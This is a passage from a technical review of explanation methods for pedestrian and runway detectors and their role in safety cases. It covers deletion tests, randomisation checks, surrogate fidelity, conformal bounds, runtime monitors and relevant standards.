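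The data fit this explanation. The rank correlation between starting response and deletion area was 0.70 in PIE, 0.82 in JAAD and 0.76 overall. Within the low-confidence group, the area was almost unrelated to the detector's confidence on the full image but still rose with the starting response on the crop. Dividing each mean area in the table by its mean starting response removes most of the rise, giving 0.25, 0.22 and 0.27 for PIE and 0.17, 0.15 and 0.22 for JAAD.

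Dividing each curve by its own starting response is unreliable for the weakest detections. If a detection starts at 0.02 and happens to reach 0.06 on one altered copy, the ratio is 3. Florez-Zela used this version only as a check. For the main comparison, he sorted the pedestrians into five bins by starting response and compared PIE with JAAD within each bin.

A difference between the data sets remained. In the three central bins, which cover starting responses from 0.2 to 0.8, D-RISE's mean deletion area was larger in PIE by 0.034, 0.043 and 0.048. All three gaps were statistically significant after correcting for testing several bins. Within each of these bins, a randomly chosen pedestrian from PIE has a larger deletion area than one from the other data set about 70% of the time. The gaps in the lowest and highest bins were small and not significant.

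D-RISE had a much smaller mean area than EigenCAM, at 0.112 against 0.350, but it had an advantage because it builds its maps by blacking out regions and tracking the same response that the deletion test measures. EigenCAM's areas also depended on the starting response, with a correlation of 0.74, which suggests that the problem lies in the test rather than in D-RISE. EigenCAM showed no significant gap between the data sets in any bin.

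Florez-Zela interprets the gap for D-RISE as a difference in faithfulness between the data sets. But if pedestrians in PIE are larger, sharper or less hidden, the detector may have more evidence left as pixels are removed, and its response would decline more slowly even with a perfect ranking of pixels. He names object size, occlusion and lighting as possible influences, but the groups were too small to separate their effects. Under either explanation, a deletion score from one city or camera does not apply to another.

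An analyst could separate map quality from the detector's robustness by also deleting pixels in random order for each pedestrian. Every curve for that pedestrian would start at the same response, and the map's advantage over random deletion would be easier to compare across detections. However, almost any map that is bright on the pedestrian should beat a random order, so a blob in the middle of the box is a stricter baseline.

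### Comparing explanations with those of random networks

The top-ranked method in a comparison can still be poor. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced a more basic control, which replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers, recomputes the map and compares it with the original. A random network has learned nothing about pedestrians, so if its map still outlines one, the outline must come from edges in the photograph or from the explanation method, and the map is useless for finding faults in what the network has learned.

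D-RISE passed a check in which the detector's weights were randomised, as its maps became unintelligible. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, tested four gradient methods on three detectors, explaining both the class and the box coordinates. They compared maps for 15 detections before and after randomisation. They scored the class maps by eye, adding points for changes in texture and intensity and deducting points for artefacts. EfficientDet-D0 scored 7 with every method and SSD512 scored 5. Faster R-CNN scored 5 with the two versions of integrated gradients but 1 with the two versions of guided backpropagation, whose checkerboard pattern remained after randomisation.

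The result therefore depended more on the detector than on the explanation method. The ranking of detectors also differs from that in DExT, where SSD512 did best in the removal tests. The test used only fifteen detections, and the verdict depends on the criterion. Padmanabhan and colleagues write at one point that all the methods pass, but conclude that only EfficientDet-D0 passes convincingly. In a second control, they trained an SSD detector on sonar images of marine debris with random labels and distorted boxes. All four methods gave maps that differed from those of the properly trained detector.

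*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for making such controls a routine statistical test. The title refers to researchers who put a dead salmon in a brain scanner in 2009, showed it photographs of people and found "brain activity" related to emotions, because they had run many comparisons without correcting for their number. According to the paper, heatmaps and several other kinds of explanation can likewise look plausible for networks with random weights. It recommends applying the same method to the trained network and a set of randomised ones, and accepting a finding only if the trained network's result is clearly different from the others. With 20 randomised networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05.

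This is harder with detectors than with classifiers. A detector with random weights may return no box that matches the pedestrian, so there is nothing to explain unless the analyst follows one raw candidate inside the network. Two of the paper's less demanding alternatives, randomising one block of layers or using a partly trained copy of the network, may keep enough of the detector working to return a matching box.

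The paper treats this kind of test as a minimal requirement, because a map may change completely when the weights change and still mark the wrong pixels in the trained detector. The deeper problem, according to the paper, is that several incompatible explanations can fit equally well. For example, if either the head or the torso is enough for a detection, and the two are the same size, a map that ranks the head first and one that ranks the torso first have the same deletion curve. The paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit, along with the remaining error of the best one.

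It also treats every explanation as a surrogate model, which the analyst should judge by its errors on a stated set of questions. Most tests of saliency maps do not apply this standard.

### Removal scores and box shifts

A good removal score does not show that an explanation predicts box shifts. Florez-Zela's score multiplies IoU by confidence, so it does not separate displacement from loss of confidence. D-Deletion and SODEx are unaffected by displacement until the overlap condition fails. Gu and colleagues, like Xiang and colleagues, also score IoU on its own, but IoU does not give the direction of the shift or its size in pixels.

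Even a deletion curve for a single edge of the box would test only how a surrogate ranks the pixels. Suppose two surrogates rank the pixels in the same order, with the legs as the most important region for the bottom edge. One predicts that hiding the legs will raise that edge by 3 pixels, and the other predicts 30. If the edge moves by 30 pixels, the first surrogate is badly wrong, but both have the same deletion curve.

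Only two of the eight tests that Shanklin and colleagues analyse, a correlation and infidelity, compare the explanation's values with the observed changes in output. The correlation would still be perfect if the surrogate's predictions were all one tenth of the observed changes. Infidelity would reveal this error if the analyst applied it to the signed shift of each edge. RMSE and $R^2$ on held-out copies would also reveal it.

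The detector runs needed for such a check have often been done already. An analyst who computes a deletion curve gets a box at every step and can save its coordinates. But the deletion images are a narrow sample, because each one hides everything the previous ones hid. If the map ranks the head above the legs, no image shows the head with the legs hidden. The random masks used to make a D-RISE map cover far more combinations, so they allow a better test if the analyst saves the boxes as well as the similarity scores.

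## What a surrogate explanation can support in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides it into claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence is material such as test results, and an argument is the reasoning that connects them. Engineers have written safety cases for pedestrian detection before. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) lists one for SMIRK, an emergency braking system. A surrogate can contribute evidence to such a case, but how much depends on the claim.

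### A short argument for pedestrian detection

Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021), in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, examine a detector whose software enlarges every box to make up for errors in position. Their first version of the argument had three parts:

- **Claim:** in the conditions the car is designed for, the enlarged box always covers the pedestrian.
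- **Evidence:** in the training images, the enlarged box always covers the box an annotator drew.
- **Link:** the training images faithfully represent the conditions the car is designed for.

Cheng and colleagues translated these statements into formal logic and tried to derive the claim with a theorem prover. They assumed a very strong link, in which whatever holds for the detector on the training images also holds on the road. The claim still did not follow, because nothing in the argument guaranteed that the annotators' boxes covered the pedestrians. If an annotator cut off an outstretched arm, the enlarged box could cover the annotation and leave the arm outside. Even complete confidence in the original evidence and link would therefore not have justified the claim. The prover derived it once they added the missing guarantee and the rule that if A covers B and B covers C, then A covers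 C.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety-argument templates for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, use the term "defeater" for a reason to doubt a claim. A defeater may be a reason to think the claim is false, such as a test image in which the box leaves out part of a pedestrian, or it may only weaken the claim's support, such as a test set without fog. Surrogates are well suited to finding both kinds because they help engineers identify conditions in which the detector may fail or the data may be sparse.

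### What each claim needs beyond a good fit

Suppose a forest fitted to YOLOv5 predicts low scores for half-hidden pedestrians more than 30 metres away. An engineer might use it to support any of these claims:

| Claim | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The detector has a weakness with distant, half-hidden pedestrians | Runs of the detector on new images of such pedestrians |
| Distance and occlusion cause the errors | Tests that change one factor while holding the others fixed |
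| A monitor based on the forest will catch the errors | The share of real errors it catches, and of correct detections it rejects, on new data |
| The detector's error rate is acceptable | Enough representative, annotated tests of the detector, and a limit derived from the hazard |

The claim that the detector has a weakness is the easiest to support. If YOLOv5 misses such pedestrians in new images, the weakness is real, whatever led the engineer to look for it. Even a surrogate that fits poorly can help. Kurzidem and colleagues identified fog density as a missing feature by examining cases their forest failed to copy. But a surrogate that reveals no weakness is not evidence that the detector has none.

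Causes are harder to establish with a surrogate. In *Output Type Before Quality*, Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026) altered 1,996 real driving clips in seven ways, including fog, blur and changes in brightness, and measured how far a driving model's planned path deviated. In one clip with altered brightness, the path deviated by 32 metres, but SHAP, the family of Shapley-based methods that includes KernelSHAP, ranked brightness eighth among the possible factors. Among comparable failures that left the driving model's written reasoning unchanged, SHAP placed the alteration in its top five in 53% of cases. The surrogate behind these rankings fitted poorly, with a mean test $R^2$ of 0.12, so a better one might have done better. However, comparing altered and unaltered clips directly, without a surrogate, revealed an effect for all seven alterations.

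A safety case that relies on a monitor needs evidence about the errors the monitor is meant to catch. Ponn and colleagues' forest predicted most of RetinaNet's results correctly but would have failed to flag more than a quarter of RetinaNet's misses.

The engineer has to test the detector itself to establish its error rate. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000, the engineer needs 2,995 independent test pedestrians with no misses. A surrogate with perfect fidelity would not reduce that number, because the engineer would first have to show that its fidelity is perfect, including on the rare misses.

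### Why high fidelity does not explain accuracy

A faithful surrogate's reliance on sensible factors is weak support for a claim that the detector is accurate, because the surrogate can miss what makes the detector accurate. In Eshbaugh's experiments, a network that predicted medical insurance costs reached an $R^2$ of 0.87 on the actual costs, compared with 0.78 for a linear model fitted directly to the data. A linear surrogate matched the network's predictions with an $R^2$ of 0.92 but reached only 0.67 on the actual costs, so it had lost what made the network better than a simple model.

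In another experiment, Eshbaugh trained a network on California house prices in the middle 80% of the income range and also tested it on the top and bottom tenths. The surrogate's fidelity was about 0.65 in both the middle range and the top tenth, but the network's RMSE rose from 0.52 to 0.93. Monitoring fidelity alone would not have revealed this increase in error. In the bottom tenth, fidelity fell to 0.29 while the network's RMSE barely changed, at 0.55.

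These were linear surrogates for networks that predict one number from tabular data, so the sizes of the effects do not carry over to detectors. The cause does carry over, because a detector surrogate's fidelity is also calculated without the correct answer and can stay the same while the detector gets worse.

### An assurance pattern for interpretability

Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, provide a reusable argument for the claim that a model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context. To use it, a project has to justify three choices:

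- **Method:** the explanation is of the right type and sufficiently faithful to the model.
- **Context:** the right people receive it at the right time, in a setting where they can use it.
- **Format:** those people can understand it.

Their example is a system for diagnosing retinal disease. One network turns an eye scan into a map of tissue types, and a second network uses the map to suggest a diagnosis. Clinicians see the map alongside each diagnosis, and the two steps resemble how they work themselves. Neither network has an explanation of its inner workings, so a project can satisfy the pattern without a surrogate.

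A forest over scene features could meet all three requirements for engineers planning road tests. It describes the detector's general behaviour, it is available before release, and a path such as "more than 30 metres away, more than 40% hidden" is easy to understand. The forest would be the wrong type of explanation for an investigator who wants to know why the detector missed one pedestrian before a collision. A local surrogate fitted to the image of that pedestrian would be better.

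Ward and Habli do not set a minimum fidelity, so each project has to choose and defend its own. Average fidelity is a poor choice for box shifts because forests copy small shifts better than large ones. Ward and Habli also warn that high-fidelity explanations can mislead people. Such explanations may not reflect causes, several different ones may fit equally well, and a small change in the input may produce a different one.

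The pattern supports a claim about interpretability within a wider safety case, but a project could satisfy all of it with a detector that misses one pedestrian in five. Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2021) reached a similar conclusion in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, using a network that predicts when intensive-care patients can come off a ventilator. They found explanations useful for checking that predictions rest on clinically meaningful factors, but not sufficient to assure safety. They also recommend producing new explanations whenever the model changes. This applies to surrogates too, because a surrogate fitted to an earlier version of a detector is not evidence about the current one.

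### Benefits, objections and replies

Engineers may use a surrogate because it lets them keep the more accurate model. In the ventilator study, Jia and colleagues measured how well different models distinguished patients who were ready to come off the ventilator from those who were not, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The neural network scored 0.92, logistic regression 0.83 and a decision tree 0.81. They kept the network and explained it afterwards. A surrogate lets engineers do the same with a detector, and trace a decision, such as a lower speed limit at dusk, to a factor they can name and measure.

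Surrogates can also expose gaps in the test data. If only four of 36,000 test objects fall into a leaf for cyclists in rain at dusk, the test provides almost no evidence of how reliably the detector finds such cyclists, even if it found all four.

Surrogate explanations can also make testing more efficient. Suppose 10% of pedestrians are half-hidden, and the detector misses 20% of these and 2% of the others. A random sample of 1,000 pedestrians would contain about 38 misses. If the surrogate leads the engineer to draw half the sample from half-hidden pedestrians, it would contain about 110 misses, nearly three times as many to study for the same annotation work. The miss rate in that sample would be 11%, higher than the rate on the road, so the engineer has to weight the two groups' miss rates by how common each group is, which gives 3.8%.

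A surrogate only approximates the detector. The approximation error matters little when engineers use the surrogate only to choose which tests to run, because they then judge the detector by its own results. The error matters much more when a car relies on the surrogate's prediction. Engineers then have to measure the error and allow for it, which may leave a margin too wide to be useful.

Missing features are harder to deal with. Unexplained differences in scores can reveal a missing feature, as they did with fog density, but only if the data contain enough cases affected by it. If no training drive had a cracked lens, there would be no unexplained scores to show that this feature was missing.

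Rare large errors are the most serious difficulty because they are the most dangerous and a forest predicts them worst. More examples from simulation would help, provided the simulated errors resemble real ones. Otherwise, the safety case needs separate evidence for large errors.

Priyadershi and colleagues defend a limited role for explanations that do not establish causes: suggesting possible triggers and helping engineers decide what to investigate first, provided nobody treats them as the main causal evidence. This position is reasonable and also applies to surrogates with a mediocre fit.

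### From a predicted shift to a safe limit

Suppose a forest predicts that the centre of a pedestrian's box is 4 pixels from its true position. Suppose also that its predictions were within 7 pixels of the actual shift for 99% of annotated detections not used to train the forest. The prediction then supports a limit of 4 + 7 = 11 pixels, but not a limit of 5 pixels, even though the predicted shift is below 5.

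Conformal prediction is a way to calculate such a bound with a guarantee. The analyst takes $n$ calibration cases, sorts the errors $|f_j-g_j|$ from smallest to largest, and uses the error in position

$$k=\lceil 0.99\,(n+1)\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 cases, the bound is the 990th smallest error. With fewer than 99 cases, $k$ is larger than $n$, and the method gives no finite bound at this level.

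Bao, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems*, state that guarantees of this kind require the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A bound calibrated on dry summer days is therefore not guaranteed to hold in snow, and 999 consecutive video frames of ten pedestrians do not count as 999 separate cases. Changing the city or camera may also matter. Florez-Zela found that deletion results for the same detector differed between two sets of driving video.

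Even under the right conditions, the guarantee holds only on average over all cases. If 50 of 1,000 detections have large shifts, the ten that exceed the bound may all be among those 50, so the bound would fail for one large shift in five. The analyst can calibrate separately for each range of predicted shift, but every range needs at least 99 cases. The earlier example of 1,000 detections had only 20 with a large predicted shift, too few to calibrate that range.

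The limit of 11 pixels applies only to pedestrians the detector finds. If it misses more than 1% of pedestrians, no finite limit can hold for 99% of all pedestrians, because the missed ones have no box to measure.

The analyst should also check whether the surrogate gives a tighter limit than measuring the detector's shifts directly. Direct measurement might show that 99% of the detector's boxes are within 9 pixels of the correct position. If the surrogate's limit is its predicted shift plus a margin of 7 pixels, a prediction of 1 pixel gives a tighter limit of 8, but a prediction of 4 gives a looser limit of 11.

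### Enlarged boxes

Cheng and colleagues' software protects more directly against misplaced boxes. For each training image, they measure how much the predicted box would have to grow to cover the annotated one. They then enlarge every box predicted on the road by the largest factors they found. In their small example, these are 1.9 for width and 1.2 for height, so a box of 40 by 100 pixels becomes 76 by 120. The enlarged box still covers the pedestrian if the detector placed the original up to 18 pixels too far to one side.

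A perfectly placed box enlarged in this way has an IoU of 0.44 with the ground truth, so it would count as a miss under the usual threshold of 0.5. Yet it contains the whole pedestrian, and a car that never enters the box cannot hit them. A smaller box with an IoU above 0.5 may leave out an arm or a leg. Cheng and colleagues therefore argue that a higher IoU does not necessarily mean greater safety.

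Enlargement makes the car treat free road as occupied, and it doesn't help with pedestrians the detector misses. The enlargement factors come from training images, on which detectors usually do better than on new ones, so the factors may be too small in practice.

Conformal calibration on separate images could address this last problem. Bao and colleagues recommend calibrating on whether the resulting set of decisions is safe rather than on whether a prediction set contains the true value. For a detector, this could mean finding, for each of 999 pedestrians, the smallest box enlargement that covers the pedestrian, then using the 990th smallest of these enlargements. Boxes that are already too large would need no enlargement, although an ordinary error measure would count them as wrong. This version for boxes is an extrapolation from Bao and colleagues' general method, for which they discuss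 moving obstacles as one application.

### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor rejects detections, or whole images, that look unreliable. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested three monitors on a small YOLOv5 model that finds runways for landing aircraft. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the intended range. The second flags images whose brightness, saturation, entropy or amount of edge detail is unusual relative to the training data. The third looks for unusual values in the network's last layer before the output.

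The detector made an error on about 20% of 2,212 synthetic images at a strict IoU threshold of 0.7. The next table shows the results per 1,000 images, with the last column calculated from the others.

| Monitors | Wrong results rejected | Wrong results accepted | Correct results rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Network values only | 40 | 162 | 66 | 18.1% |
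| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 | 17.7% |

For every 1,000 images, the three monitors together caught 97 errors, nearly half the total, but rejected 408 images. Rejecting the same number at random would have caught about 82 errors. The monitor of network values lowered the error rate among accepted images almost as much and rejected far fewer images. Dario and colleagues conclude that the systems are still available too rarely for safety-critical use.

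The monitor of image properties was more useful for degraded images. When heavy noise caused errors in 82% of images, it rejected all of them. None of these monitors explains an error in terms an engineer could use to improve the detector, but the study measures how many errors remain and how much the monitors reduce availability, which are the measurements a safety case needs.

### A fuzzy-rule monitor in a safety case

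In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) built a monitor with readable rules and used it in a safety case. The monitor predicts whether a large YOLOv5 model will make an error in given conditions, so it is a surrogate for the detector's reliability rather than for its scores or boxes. They trained it on 6,127 images from BDD100K, a collection of driving images, and kept 2,626 for testing. Its inputs were the weather, scene, time of day, and image properties such as brightness and contrast.

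The method sorts images into overlapping groups, each with a typical example called a prototype. The degree to which conditions $o$ belong to the group with prototype $p$ is

$$\mu(o)=\frac{1}{1+\lVert o-p\rVert^2/\sigma^2}$$

which is 1 at the prototype and 0.5 at a distance of $\sigma$. Each group has a rule of the form "if the conditions resemble this prototype, expect an error". Training produced ten groups, two of which the rules marked as unreliable: dark images of city streets on clear nights, and certain images of city streets under overcast skies.

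Salvi and colleagues turned the groups into a written specification of the conditions in which the car may use the detector, and excluded the two unreliable groups. This makes the decision traceable, but the specification describes each exclusion by a single point, for example a brightness of 18.167 and a contrast score of 2.18. An engineer still has to decide how far the exclusion extends around that point. Salvi and colleagues acknowledge that a single prototype may represent its group poorly.

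They then built a safety case for a stopped car ahead. In the permitted conditions, they estimated an error rate of 0.23 per image. They assumed a stopped car every 500 metres, which at 40 km/h and ten images per second gives a probability of 0.0022 per image. They also assumed that every missed car leads to a crash. Multiplying the three numbers gives

$$0.23\times 0.0022\times 1\approx 0.0005$$

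hazardous errors per image, or about 18 per hour. This greatly overstates the crash rate, because by their own account a crash requires a run of missed detections. They leave the acceptable limit to a safety expert, so the calculation gives the expert a figure to judge but does not show that the system is safe.

The results do not support the abstract's claim that the fuzzy monitor increased safety more than other monitors did. It caught errors in 1.75% of the test images and missed them in about 40%, while a decision tree caught errors in 19% and random guessing in 20%. The error rate within the permitted conditions was about 41%, which left considerable room for improvement, although Salvi and colleagues argue that there was little to gain because the specification had already excluded unreliable conditions.

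The monitor caught none of the hazardous errors and had the highest remaining hazard of the five monitors. The percentages imply only about a dozen such errors in the test, so this ranking is uncertain. The monitor was clearly better on availability, wrongly rejecting 3% of images in the hazard test, compared with 39% to 77% for the others. The rules helped engineers write a specification and organise a safety case, but the study provides no good evidence that they prevent accidents.

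### Standards and law

Neither the two road-vehicle standards nor the European rules for aviation and AI treat an explanation as sufficient evidence of safety. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise from the limits of a function when nothing is broken, as when a detector performs badly in fog. It requires engineers to identify the conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It lists explainability among the properties relevant to safety and requires an analysis of errors, faults and functional insufficiencies. According to Priyadershi and colleagues, such standards describe required outcomes without prescribing methods.

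Priyadershi and colleagues derived 19 criteria from these two standards, the general vehicle safety standard ISO 26262 and AMLAS, a guide to assuring machine learning. They assessed whether six types of explanation could in principle meet each criterion. SHAP met four fully and six partly. It failed nine, including one that requires a chain from cause to hazard, which a ranked list of factors does not contain. Grad-CAM heatmaps failed 14. Causal models failed none, although the one the researchers fitted showed effects for only three of the seven alterations at their chosen significance level.

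Their result depends partly on how they interpret the standards. They take "causal" there to require evidence about what would happen if someone changed a factor, and acknowledge that other readings would favour causal models less. They also did the scoring themselves. On their reading, some stages require an explanation of the right type, but having one is never enough for compliance because its content may still be wrong.

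Article 13 of the EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their output. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, so a good explanation cannot make up for poor performance. These requirements apply only indirectly to cars and aircraft, because the Act requires EU authorities to take them into account when writing new rules under existing vehicle and aviation law.

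The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in NPA 2025-07. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that they cover explainability alongside technical robustness, safety risk mitigation and human oversight, and that a second proposal will connect them to existing aviation rules. EASA's earlier guidance on machine learning, dated March 2024, also treats explainability and learning assurance as separate topics. An aircraft maker that could explain every runway detection would therefore still have to show that it had trained and tested the detector properly.
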